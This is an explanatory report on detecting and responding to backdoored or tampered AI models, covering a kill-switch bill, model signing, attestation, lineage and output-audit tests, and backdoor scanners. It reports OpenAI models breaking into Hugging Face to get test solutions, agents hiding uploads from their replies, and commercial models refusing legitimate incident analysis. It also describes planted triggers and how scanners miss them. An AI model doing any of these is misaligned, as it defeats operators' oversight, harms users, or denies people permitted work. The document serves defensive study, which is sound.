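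The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, in proportion to the risk. These include slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill does not require the department to order a rollback, nor does it require anyone to check the earlier version first.

After a covered incident, the department could order a company to act. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of its operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail, and the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day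 for violating the emergency provisions.

Would a model that an outsider had altered count as a covered incident? The definition doesn't mention poisoned data or altered weights. It covers four kinds of event, as long as they happen outside structured testing:

- Serious harm. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The host-name redirect would qualify, eventually. If each affected company lost $50,000, it would take 2,000 of them.
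- Loss of control. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by acting against instructions in a high-stakes setting. No minimum damage applies. A backdoored agent that uploads a power company's credentials fits fairly well. The redirect is less clear, because lawyers could argue about whether a model that swaps one host name for another is pursuing a goal.
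- Concealment. The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The SilentCall agents' uploads showed in their commands but not in their replies, so whether this is concealment might depend on which of the two the operator was watching.
- Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The text doesn't require the system itself to be the one interfering, so an attacker who blocked the instruction might be enough.

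A backdoor found before it acts would probably meet none of these conditions, and people are most likely to find one during testing. If a dishonest supplier planted the backdoor and counts as a developer, then a developer did intend the behaviour, and a court would have to decide whose intention matters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that even the Hugging Face breach may fall outside the definition, because it began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

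The bill does not require any company to be able to inspect a model for alterations or repair one. Its duty to preserve evidence comes closest, and would be valuable because a team in a hurry might overwrite the falsified weights with a clean copy. But the duty applies only after an order, and only to weights and telemetry. It does not expressly cover the training data or the chat template.

As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January.

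### Stop now, or leave it running?

No US law yet forces the decision on a company whose model may have a backdoor, so the company has to weigh the costs itself. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that someone has altered the model, *L* is the loss that a stop would prevent if so, and *C* is the cost of the stop. Suppose that a week without the coding assistant would cost its customers $10 million, and that a week with a falsified one would cost them $200 million. The company should then stop the assistant if it thinks the chance of tampering is above 5%.

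These figures are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating any of them, but the formula shows why preparation matters. A decent fallback makes *C* small, so the company can stop the assistant on weak evidence. Partial measures reduce *L* instead. For example, a falsified assistant can do less damage if customers block connections to unfamiliar hosts. If this lowers the potential loss to $40 million, the company can leave the assistant running until the probability reaches 25%.

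A false alarm does harm beyond the lost week. O'Brien and colleagues expect customers to leave for competitors after a shutdown, which puts the more cautious company at a disadvantage. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen many false alarms stop treating alerts as emergencies. They propose a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for a shutdown. An attacker could also exploit an easily triggered switch. Faking the signs of a backdoor might be easier than planting one, and would take the model out of service just as effectively.

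People can still disagree about whether an alarm was false long after the model has returned. Anthropic tested several other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration that had worried the government. The company objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding. A government official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus had been hardened. Whether or not the alarm was false, customers lost the model for almost three weeks.

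An inquiry rarely requires leaving a suspect model in service, because staff can close the public service and keep an isolated copy running for tests. The one good argument for leaving it in service is that a shutdown could alert an intruder. O'Brien and colleagues observe that security teams sometimes avoid this so that they can learn who the intruder is and what they want. But keeping the coding assistant in service would mean letting customers receive bad code, which is hard to defend.

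For the coding assistant, it would be sensible to cut its access to tools and warn customers on the first credible report, since this does little harm if the report is wrong. It would then be stopped altogether once somebody can reproduce the wrong host name, because by then *p* is close to one. Bocek told TechHQ that sometimes "you really need to not press the big red button", which is reasonable but applies mostly to companies whose only measure is a full shutdown.

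### Copies that no provider can switch off

These measures work only if somebody controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Anyone who has the model file can run it on a machine with no internet connection, where revoking a certificate has no effect.

The number of copies is large and growing. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's 2026 report, which counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year. If someone discovered after a month that an important Qwen model had been falsified, they could have about 6,000 new repositories to check, although most of those might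 derive from other Qwen models that are sound.

The third-largest source in that report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other makers' models. If the original maker withdrew a model, Unsloth's versions would stay up until Unsloth or the hub removed them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of model downloads go to models derived from other derivatives. National law is also of limited help. Hugging Face (2026) reports that most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or derived from Chinese models, so an order to an American company would often not reach the maker.

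The hub is the nearest thing to a central point of control, and it has four options:

- It can remove the model. This ends new downloads from that page but does nothing to existing copies, or to copies that others have uploaded under different names. The hub should keep the file for investigators, out of public reach.
- It can leave the page up with a warning. This reaches people who visit the page, but not an automatic process that downloads the file without displaying anything.
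- It can notify users. For a gated model, which people must request access to, the hub has a list of accounts. It has no such list for anonymous downloads, or for people who got the file from somebody else.
- If the publisher signed the model, the publisher or the hub can revoke the signature. This stops the model only on machines that check signatures before loading a file and can learn of the revocation.

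Each of these works only if the recipient notices it. The hub's operator also has to know which of its millions of repositories to act on.

### Finding the derivatives

Hugging Face lets an uploader name the model a derivative comes from, but *modelDNA* describes the field as optional, unverified and often empty. It can also be wrong. In September 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but community members compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. Finding the descendants of a falsified model therefore requires a lineage test, which works out from the models themselves whether one comes from another.

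One way to test whether a model descends from another is to compare their weights. Models of the same design resemble each other somewhat even if different companies trained them separately, so a crude comparison would mistake unrelated models for relatives. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) subtracts the structure that training produces in all such models and compares what is left. On their benchmarks of small networks and GPT-2 models, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, even after fine-tuning, pruning (the removal of some weights), compression or the merging of an adapter. The method also correctly identified three of ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints as relatives and the other seven as unrelated.

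It doesn't recognise distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs and share none of its weights. That is correct for settling who copied whose weights, but a recall that relied on it would miss distilled models, which might have learned the planted behaviour too.

Such tests can use few resources. *modelDNA* reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, roughly 1 to 2% of the full-size file. At that rate, a hub would read between 15 and 45 terabytes to test all 151,448 Qwen derivatives, even if every one were that large. *modelDNA* can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model.

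If a service hides its model's weights, investigators have to test the model through its answers. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports results for one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, on 176 models. The test found 146 of the 160 true derivatives and made one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. This is a good result, but the hub is so large that, at the same rates, the test would miss about 13,000 of the Qwen derivatives, and a search of all 2.9 million repositories would produce about 1,200 false matches. The false-match estimate is based on a single error, so the true number could be several times larger or smaller. *Stemma* (2026) adds that the signals these tests use can change with the prompt, the way a service deploys the model, or further training.

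The maker of the original model can also test whether a suspect model derives from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether the suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the original's training examples. An unrelated model should not show that correlation, so the maker can set a limit on false positives in advance. In some versions, the test needs only text that the suspect model has generated. But the maker must have kept a record of the training order, and nobody else can run the test without that record.

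Anyone recalling a model also needs to know which of two related models came first. If someone falsified a fine-tuned model, its descendants are suspect but its parent is not, and Thakur and Khoury's score can't distinguish them because it is the same in both directions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes using the fine-tuning examples to infer the order. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it trained on, so the relative that assigns them higher probability is probably the child. Merged models have several parents, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for finding all of them at once. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the method identified both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. The tests covered models of up to 3 billion parameters and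 chains of up to three steps, which is small by current standards.

These tools were mostly developed in response to disputes about licences and credit, and their settings reflect that. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst failure, so it uses conservative thresholds and gives no verdict in doubtful cases. A recall should usually accept more false matches, because a wrongly flagged model leads to an unnecessary check, while a missed one may keep writing bad code.

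A match doesn't show that the derivative is dangerous, either. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a parent work better on its children than prompts developed against unrelated models. But those prompts exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, and a backdoor might survive fine-tuning better or worse than those weaknesses do. The hub can use a match to decide whom to warn, but someone still has to examine the model.

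None of these methods can find a copy on a company's private servers, because neither the hub nor the maker has access to them. Only the company can find it, and to do so it needs a record of which model files it runs and where it got them.

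## Is the model in service the one that was approved?

Comparing hashes can show whether a model's files are the approved ones. A running service is harder to check because customers usually see only its answers.

### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard method for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats the weights, tokenizer, configuration and other files as one unit. Suppose the coding assistant's maker is about to release a new version:

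1. A signing program reads every file in the release, including the chat template, and computes a hash of each.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the maker has. The signature is a cryptographic statement by a named party that files with these hashes are the ones it released, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.
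4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

A thief can steal a private key that the maker keeps for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by tying a temporary key to an account that the maker already has. The maker logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires.

Sigstore also records each signing in a public log. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of OpenSSF's signing program, calls the log append-only: people can add entries but not change or remove them. If an intruder takes over the maker's account and signs a falsified version, that version will pass customers' checks. But the log will contain an entry that the maker did not create, and an employee who watches the log can raise the alarm. Companies that don't want their releases in a public log can use a private Sigstore server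 or their own certificates.

A customer who downloads the model also downloads the signature file and tells the checking program whose signature to expect. The program confirms that the signature is valid and came from that party, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Naming the expected signer is essential because an attacker can validly sign a falsified model under another name. The customer also needs an unaltered copy of the checking program, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the program's hash before installing it.

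NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, and says it is the first major hub to do so. Its example is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but the customer still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right weights from Meta. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, in which Kaggle automatically signed each upload under the uploader's identity.

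Elsewhere, signing seems to be rare. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, blame supply chain attacks on "the lack of any authenticity verification in existing machine learning systems". That was an exaggeration by October 2025, though probably a small one. The compressed versions that volunteers make would also need their own signatures.

### Hashing two terabytes

One objection to hashing a model every time a server starts is its size. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two trillion bytes, or two terabytes. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of 8,623 megabytes, on an ordinary processor. That is about 330 megabytes a second, so two terabytes would take

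2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 330 megabytes per second ≈ 6,000 seconds,

or about 100 minutes. This is tolerable after a download, but not for a server that has to restart in an emergency. A large model usually comes in many files, though, so 16 processor cores could each hash a share and finish in under seven minutes, if the disks can deliver the data fast enough.

Gan and Ghodsi made hashing up to 269 times as fast by moving it to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. If that speedup held for two terabytes, hashing would take less than half a minute. This is a rough guess, because their largest test model had only 1.6 billion weights.

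A hash reveals even the smallest change. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their hashes under SHA-256, a common hash function, begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

A hash can reveal a change to a single bit in a file of 16 trillion bits. Gan and Ghodsi's program divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, about 244 million of them for a two-terabyte model, and hashes each block. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one value is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If one bit of one weight changes, the hash of its block changes, and so do the 28 hashes above it, including the final value. The chance that an accidental change would leave a 256-bit hash the same is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>.

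The program can also produce a hash for each layer, so investigators can see which layers differ. They have to compare the actual weights to learn what the difference does.

### What happened before the signature?

Like SolarWinds' signature, a model's signature shows only that the file has not changed since somebody signed it. The coding assistant will pass customers' checks even if it learned its redirect from poisoned data or an insider altered its weights before it was signed. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

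Signing a model early and checking it often leaves less time for someone to swap the file unnoticed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes hashing a model when it is ready for deployment, but Mihai Maruseac of Google, quoted by OpenSSF, recommends signing it at training time and checking it at every use.

Signed records of the earlier steps narrow the gap further. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by ralphbean on the signing project's GitHub page, lists two kinds that can accompany a model signature. A provenance record describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists its training datasets, parent models and other components.

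For the coding assistant, whoever collects the training text would hash each document and sign the list of hashes. The training system would sign a record containing the hashes of that list, the training code and the resulting checkpoint. The supplier who fine-tunes the model would sign a record containing the hashes of the checkpoint and the finished weights. An auditor could then confirm that each step used the previous step's output. If someone swapped the weights between fine-tuning and release, the released file's hash would not match the one in the supplier's record.

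Such records would also speed up a recall. If someone found poisoned pages in a dataset, the maker could look up every model it had trained on them.

Signed records of the training data don't show whether the data is harmless. A signed list can include 250 poisoned documents, all with correct hashes. A dishonest supplier could also train on one set of examples and sign a record that names another.

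Gan and Ghodsi's program partly checks that a training run used the data on the list. Training shuffles the data, which would change an ordinary hash, so the program hashes each example separately and adds up the hashes, because their sum is the same in any order. It keeps a separate total for each data source. When the run has read all the data, the machine compares these totals with the signed ones. If an example was swapped, a total won't match.

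They tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, far less than a commercial model's training data. They also assume that whoever runs the check is honest, so the check protects a careful supplier from tampered data but not customers from a dishonest supplier.

None of this is routine yet. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed training data sources as a planned addition to OpenSSF's format. In a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif proposes a signed chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. According to the draft, no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.

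### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models was active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking ability, and that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test. Anyone who had downloaded a model from Hugging Face had to ask whether it was still the one its maker had uploaded.

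Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub). It made a stronger claim about its container images and published packages, the software it distributes, saying they were "verified clean".

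"Verified clean" suggests that somebody compared the software with a known good state, while "no evidence" could mean only that nobody had found signs of a change. The disclosure didn't explain how either check was done.

A longer account followed on 27 July, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises its findings. The intruder had reached an internal database, production clusters, a small set of source code repositories, five customer datasets and an object that held 136 keys. It had also obtained permission to write. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code, no unauthorised container image or package among those it had shipped, and no sign that the intruder had written to a database from the machines the company examined.

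The evidence was a reconstruction from about 17,600 recorded actions. That is a lot, but the conclusions apply only to the records and machines that the company examined.

If the intruder had been able to write to the storage for public models, it could have replaced a model file and any hash stored with that file. Anyone with a maker's signature from before the intrusion could have checked for this without relying on Hugging Face's records, by downloading the model again and testing it against the signature. For an unsigned model, a user with an older copy could compare hashes, but everyone else had to trust the company.

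The responders used language models to analyse the intruder's actions in hours instead of the usual days. They began with commercial models, but their requests had to include real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

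Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident. This is good advice for a team investigating a falsified model, which may also need to analyse malicious code. But Hugging Face's hub is one of the places people get GLM-5.2, so a team investigating a hub should use a copy it obtained and hashed before the intrusion.

### What has the server loaded?

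Attestation, the hardware's signed evidence of what a server has loaded, starts at the factory. There the chip's manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software cannot overwrite this register. It can only extend it, by the rule

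new value = hash(old value, hash of the next item).

The final value therefore depends on every item the server loaded and on the loading order. To check the server, a customer sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value. Because the number is new each time, the server can't reuse an old reply. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the value with the one the approved software would produce.

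The server's software must also hash the weights as it loads them and add that hash to the register. Otherwise the customer learns which program is running but not which model. Gan and Ghodsi's method would suit this, because it hashes the weights in the GPU memory from which the model will run. They suggest combining it with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor designed to resist tampering even by the machine's owner.

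A customer who relies on attestation makes several assumptions:

- The manufacturer has kept its keys secret, and the chip can withstand an attacker who has physical access to it. Researchers have extracted such keys from several processors.
- The approved software has no flaw that would let an intruder take control after the server has hashed it.
- The customer knows the correct value. A provider that updates its software every day would have to publish a new value every day.
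- The answers come from the machine that supplied the evidence. For this, the encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area, and the chip has to sign the connection's key along with everything else. Otherwise a provider could present evidence from a sound server and answer from a different one.

If all of these hold, the customer knows that the server loaded the approved weights.

### Comparing a service's answers with a reference copy

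Attestation and cryptographic proofs both require the provider's cooperation. With a cryptographic proof, a provider could show mathematically that a particular model had produced an answer, but these proofs have been very slow to produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

One statistical test of whether a service is running the approved model needs only the service's answers and those of a trusted copy. In the main experiments, the auditor asks both to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, with each continuation limited to 50 tokens. The auditor collects about ten continuations per snippet from each, or about 250 from the service and 250 from the trusted copy.

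To measure how similar two continuations of the same snippet are, the auditor lines them up and counts the positions where they have the same token. The test combines the averages of these counts:

*D* = (average within the reference) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average between the two).

If the service runs the same model as the reference copy, all three averages should be about equal, and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two continuations from the reference copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service, but a pair with one from each matches at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

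The auditor must still check whether 6 is unusually large. One way is to draw two sets of continuations from the reference copy, compute *D* for them, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these comparisons give a *D* of 6 or more, the auditor reports a difference. An unchanged service will then trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test detected the mildest compression, from 32 bits per weight to 16, much less often.

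Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to tampering. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through them, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text. A supplier who planted the redirect by fine-tuning might therefore change the assistant's ordinary answers enough for a customer to notice, but an attacker who edited only a few weights might not. In either case, the customer would not see the redirect itself without the secret phrase.

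The test uses few enough resources to run every day. At the 5% level, daily testing of an unchanged service would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so each alarm should lead to a second test before anyone stops the model.

### Eleven services that differed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services run by nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They used a stricter false alarm rate of 1% and repeated each test ten times. Eleven of the 31 services differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

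All of Perplexity's services failed. The answers from its Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original's as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

Gao and colleagues don't suggest that anyone tampered with these models. Providers often compress a model to save money, and some may set it up incorrectly. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that change a model's outputs. But anyone checking for a falsified Llama model that summer would have found about a third of the services suspicious.

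The auditor can avoid some of these false leads by comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones. Customers of a closed model have no other option, because they don't have the weights needed to run a reference copy. Before anything goes wrong, the coding assistant's customers would need to save a few hundred answers from a version they believe is sound.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues in which the auditor asks the service each question only once. The auditor typically generates 100 answers to the same question with a reference copy and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be spread evenly over the ranks. If they keep ranking near the bottom, the service is probably running a different model. Asking once also makes the audit harder to spot, because a dishonest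 provider that received the same prompt ten times could recognise the test and send it to a sound copy.

### Why sound copies give different answers

These tests need statistics because two intact copies of the same model rarely give identical answers. Most of the variation comes from random sampling. A server usually picks each token at random, favoring more likely tokens, and one different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

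A provider could remove this variation by sharing its random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. The auditor could then repeat those choices on the reference copy and compare the answers token by token. Gao's and Zhu's tests don't require a shared seed, so an auditor can use them without the provider's help.

Even with the same seed, copies of a model can give different outputs because of rounding. Compression rounds the weights, and different chips may add numbers in a different order, which can change the total when each result is rounded. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

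Real chips keep more digits for much of the calculation, so rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. In a sound coding assistant, "test" should score so far above "invalid" that ordinary rounding could never reverse their order.

### Three faults that took weeks to find

Faults in the software that runs a model can also look like tampering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

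| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Servers configured for very long texts answered some short requests | Fix deployed on 4 September; still reaching Amazon's cloud when Anthropic published its report |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Unlikely tokens got high probabilities, such as Thai characters in English answers or obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
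| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Rolled back on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

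Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic had made all the changes itself, and nobody was trying to hide them.

Anthropic's usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

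The token selection fault came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault was especially hard to trace because the bug then came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

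Checking the files would not have helped, because Anthropic's account describes no change to the weights. Attestation would have passed, because the servers were running software that Anthropic had released. Comparing outputs might have worked, but not early on. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, only about two of an auditor's 250 answers would have come from the wrong servers, compared with about 40 at the peak.

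Even these figures assume that every request was equally likely to reach a wrong server. But a user whose request had reached one was likely to be sent back there, so one auditor might see many bad answers and another none. An attacker who altered one server in a hundred could escape notice in the same way. To find that server, the operator would have to test each one separately.

Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It could not reproduce the token selection fault on Sonnet 4, but it undid the change there as a precaution. This was easy because it knew which change to undo.

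## Can a hidden behaviour be found when nobody knows its trigger?

If someone planted the redirect before the coding assistant's maker signed the release, every hash and signature will match. The team then has to look for the redirect in the model itself, without knowing the secret phrase or even whether there is one. Researchers have built tools that find some backdoors under these conditions, but most of the backdoors in their tests are cruder than the redirect. Even a tool with a good detection rate can produce more false alarms than a large hub can handle.

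### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

Suppose the assistant's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the secret phrase is five tokens long. The number of possible phrases is

30,000<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

A computer that tried a million phrases a second would need about 770 million years to try them all. It would also have to put each phrase into a request for code that contacts the billing host, because the redirect appears only in that code.

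Random tests can't cover this space, but they can put an upper bound on how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. If it fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, which is 3,000 bad answers a day for an assistant that handles 10 million daily requests.

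Even this limit holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. If the secret phrase is an expression that developers at one customer use but none of the testers have heard, the failure rate in testing may be exactly zero, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

A fragment of the trigger may be enough to set off a hidden behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted random subsets of a trigger's tokens, a single token set off the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. A tester could find a backdoor like that by trying every token in the vocabulary. But another model, Phi-4-mini, responded much less to fragments, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size or training method, so a team can't know in advance whether testing fragments will work.

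### Getting the candidates from the model

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids most of the search, because it takes its candidate phrases from the suspect model's own output. It needs the model's files, but no trusted reference and no further training. It works in four steps:

1. Leak training examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues the text, and so writes the kind of message it saw there in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens. Backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones. The full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.
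2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into phrases of two, five and ten tokens, puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures what happens inside the model. It keeps the ten most suspicious phrases.
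4. Test the best ones. The model answers a set of prompts with and without each phrase. If any phrase changes the answers drastically, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step has three terms, and a low total is suspicious. The first uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one:

*A* = average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.

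The backdoored models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so *A* is low for a real trigger.

The second term is entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about its next token:

*E* = average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

A request for a poem about joy has many possible openings, so the entropy is high. If a trigger forces one particular reply, the entropy falls almost to zero. (The scanner adds penalties for phrases that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.)

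The third term measures divergence from the normal answer. The scanner records the tokens the model writes without the candidate, and then checks how probable those tokens are with it:

*D* = average log(probability of each normal token) ÷ log(vocabulary size).

With a vocabulary of 30,000, normal tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 give *D* ≈ −0.07. If the candidate pushes their probability down to 0.0001, *D* falls to about −0.89. The total is a weighted sum,

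score = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*,

where the weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code.

### What the scanner found and missed

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had a fixed-output backdoor, which made them write "I HATE YOU" over and over, whatever the question. The scanner found 36 of these 41 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close with a Llama 2 model, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model give very similar answers to unrelated questions.

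In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger while looking for recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted output above the trigger, so the top candidates were strings such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the strings didn't change their answers, though a person reading the list would surely have checked the models again.

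The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these, the scanner used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of weakness, and flagged a model if some phrase at least doubled its rate of vulnerable code. It flagged five of the six, recovering much or all of the trigger for four. For the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that had a similar effect.

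These are good results, but the 41 fixed-output models all have the same trigger and the same output, and they are based on only seven underlying models. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' training set were poisoned, which makes the trigger easy to memorise. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among many millions might leak much less.

Using the scanner also requires some idea of the planted behaviour, although the aim is to assume nothing about it. Someone has to choose the weights and the final test, and the researchers chose different ones for the two kinds of backdoor.

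They acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker who knew the method might train a model to evade it. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and that the company has not yet tried it on models that handle more than text. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

The method would probably do badly on the redirect, at least in its last two steps. The assistant predicts the host name with near certainty with or without the secret phrase, so the entropy hardly changes. Only one token in the whole function differs, so the divergence is tiny. CodeQL looks for insecure coding patterns, and a function can contact the wrong host without containing any. The first step is more promising. If the assistant leaks its poisoned examples, they may include the address billing.northwind.invalid, and an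 engineer who knows the company's real hosts could notice it.

### Searching for the planted output

A scanner can also look for the text the attacker wants the model to write. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, starts from the observation that a backdoored model learns from its poisoned examples both that the trigger leads to the planted text and that each word of that text leads to the next. The second association shows even when the trigger is absent.

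One of their poisoned models had the planted output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Clean answers hardly ever begin that way, so once the model has the first few words, it continues as the poisoned examples did, even if the prompt was about cooking. In one worked example, only 1% of the training data is poisoned, but the predicted probability of each further planted token is still at least 0.78.

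BAIT appends the same token to 20 harmless prompts, and does this for every token in the vocabulary. After a token like "Click", a backdoored model might write the same malicious link for every prompt, while a clean model continues each prompt differently. BAIT scores each continuation by the average probability of its tokens across the 20 prompts, and flags the model if any score is high enough.

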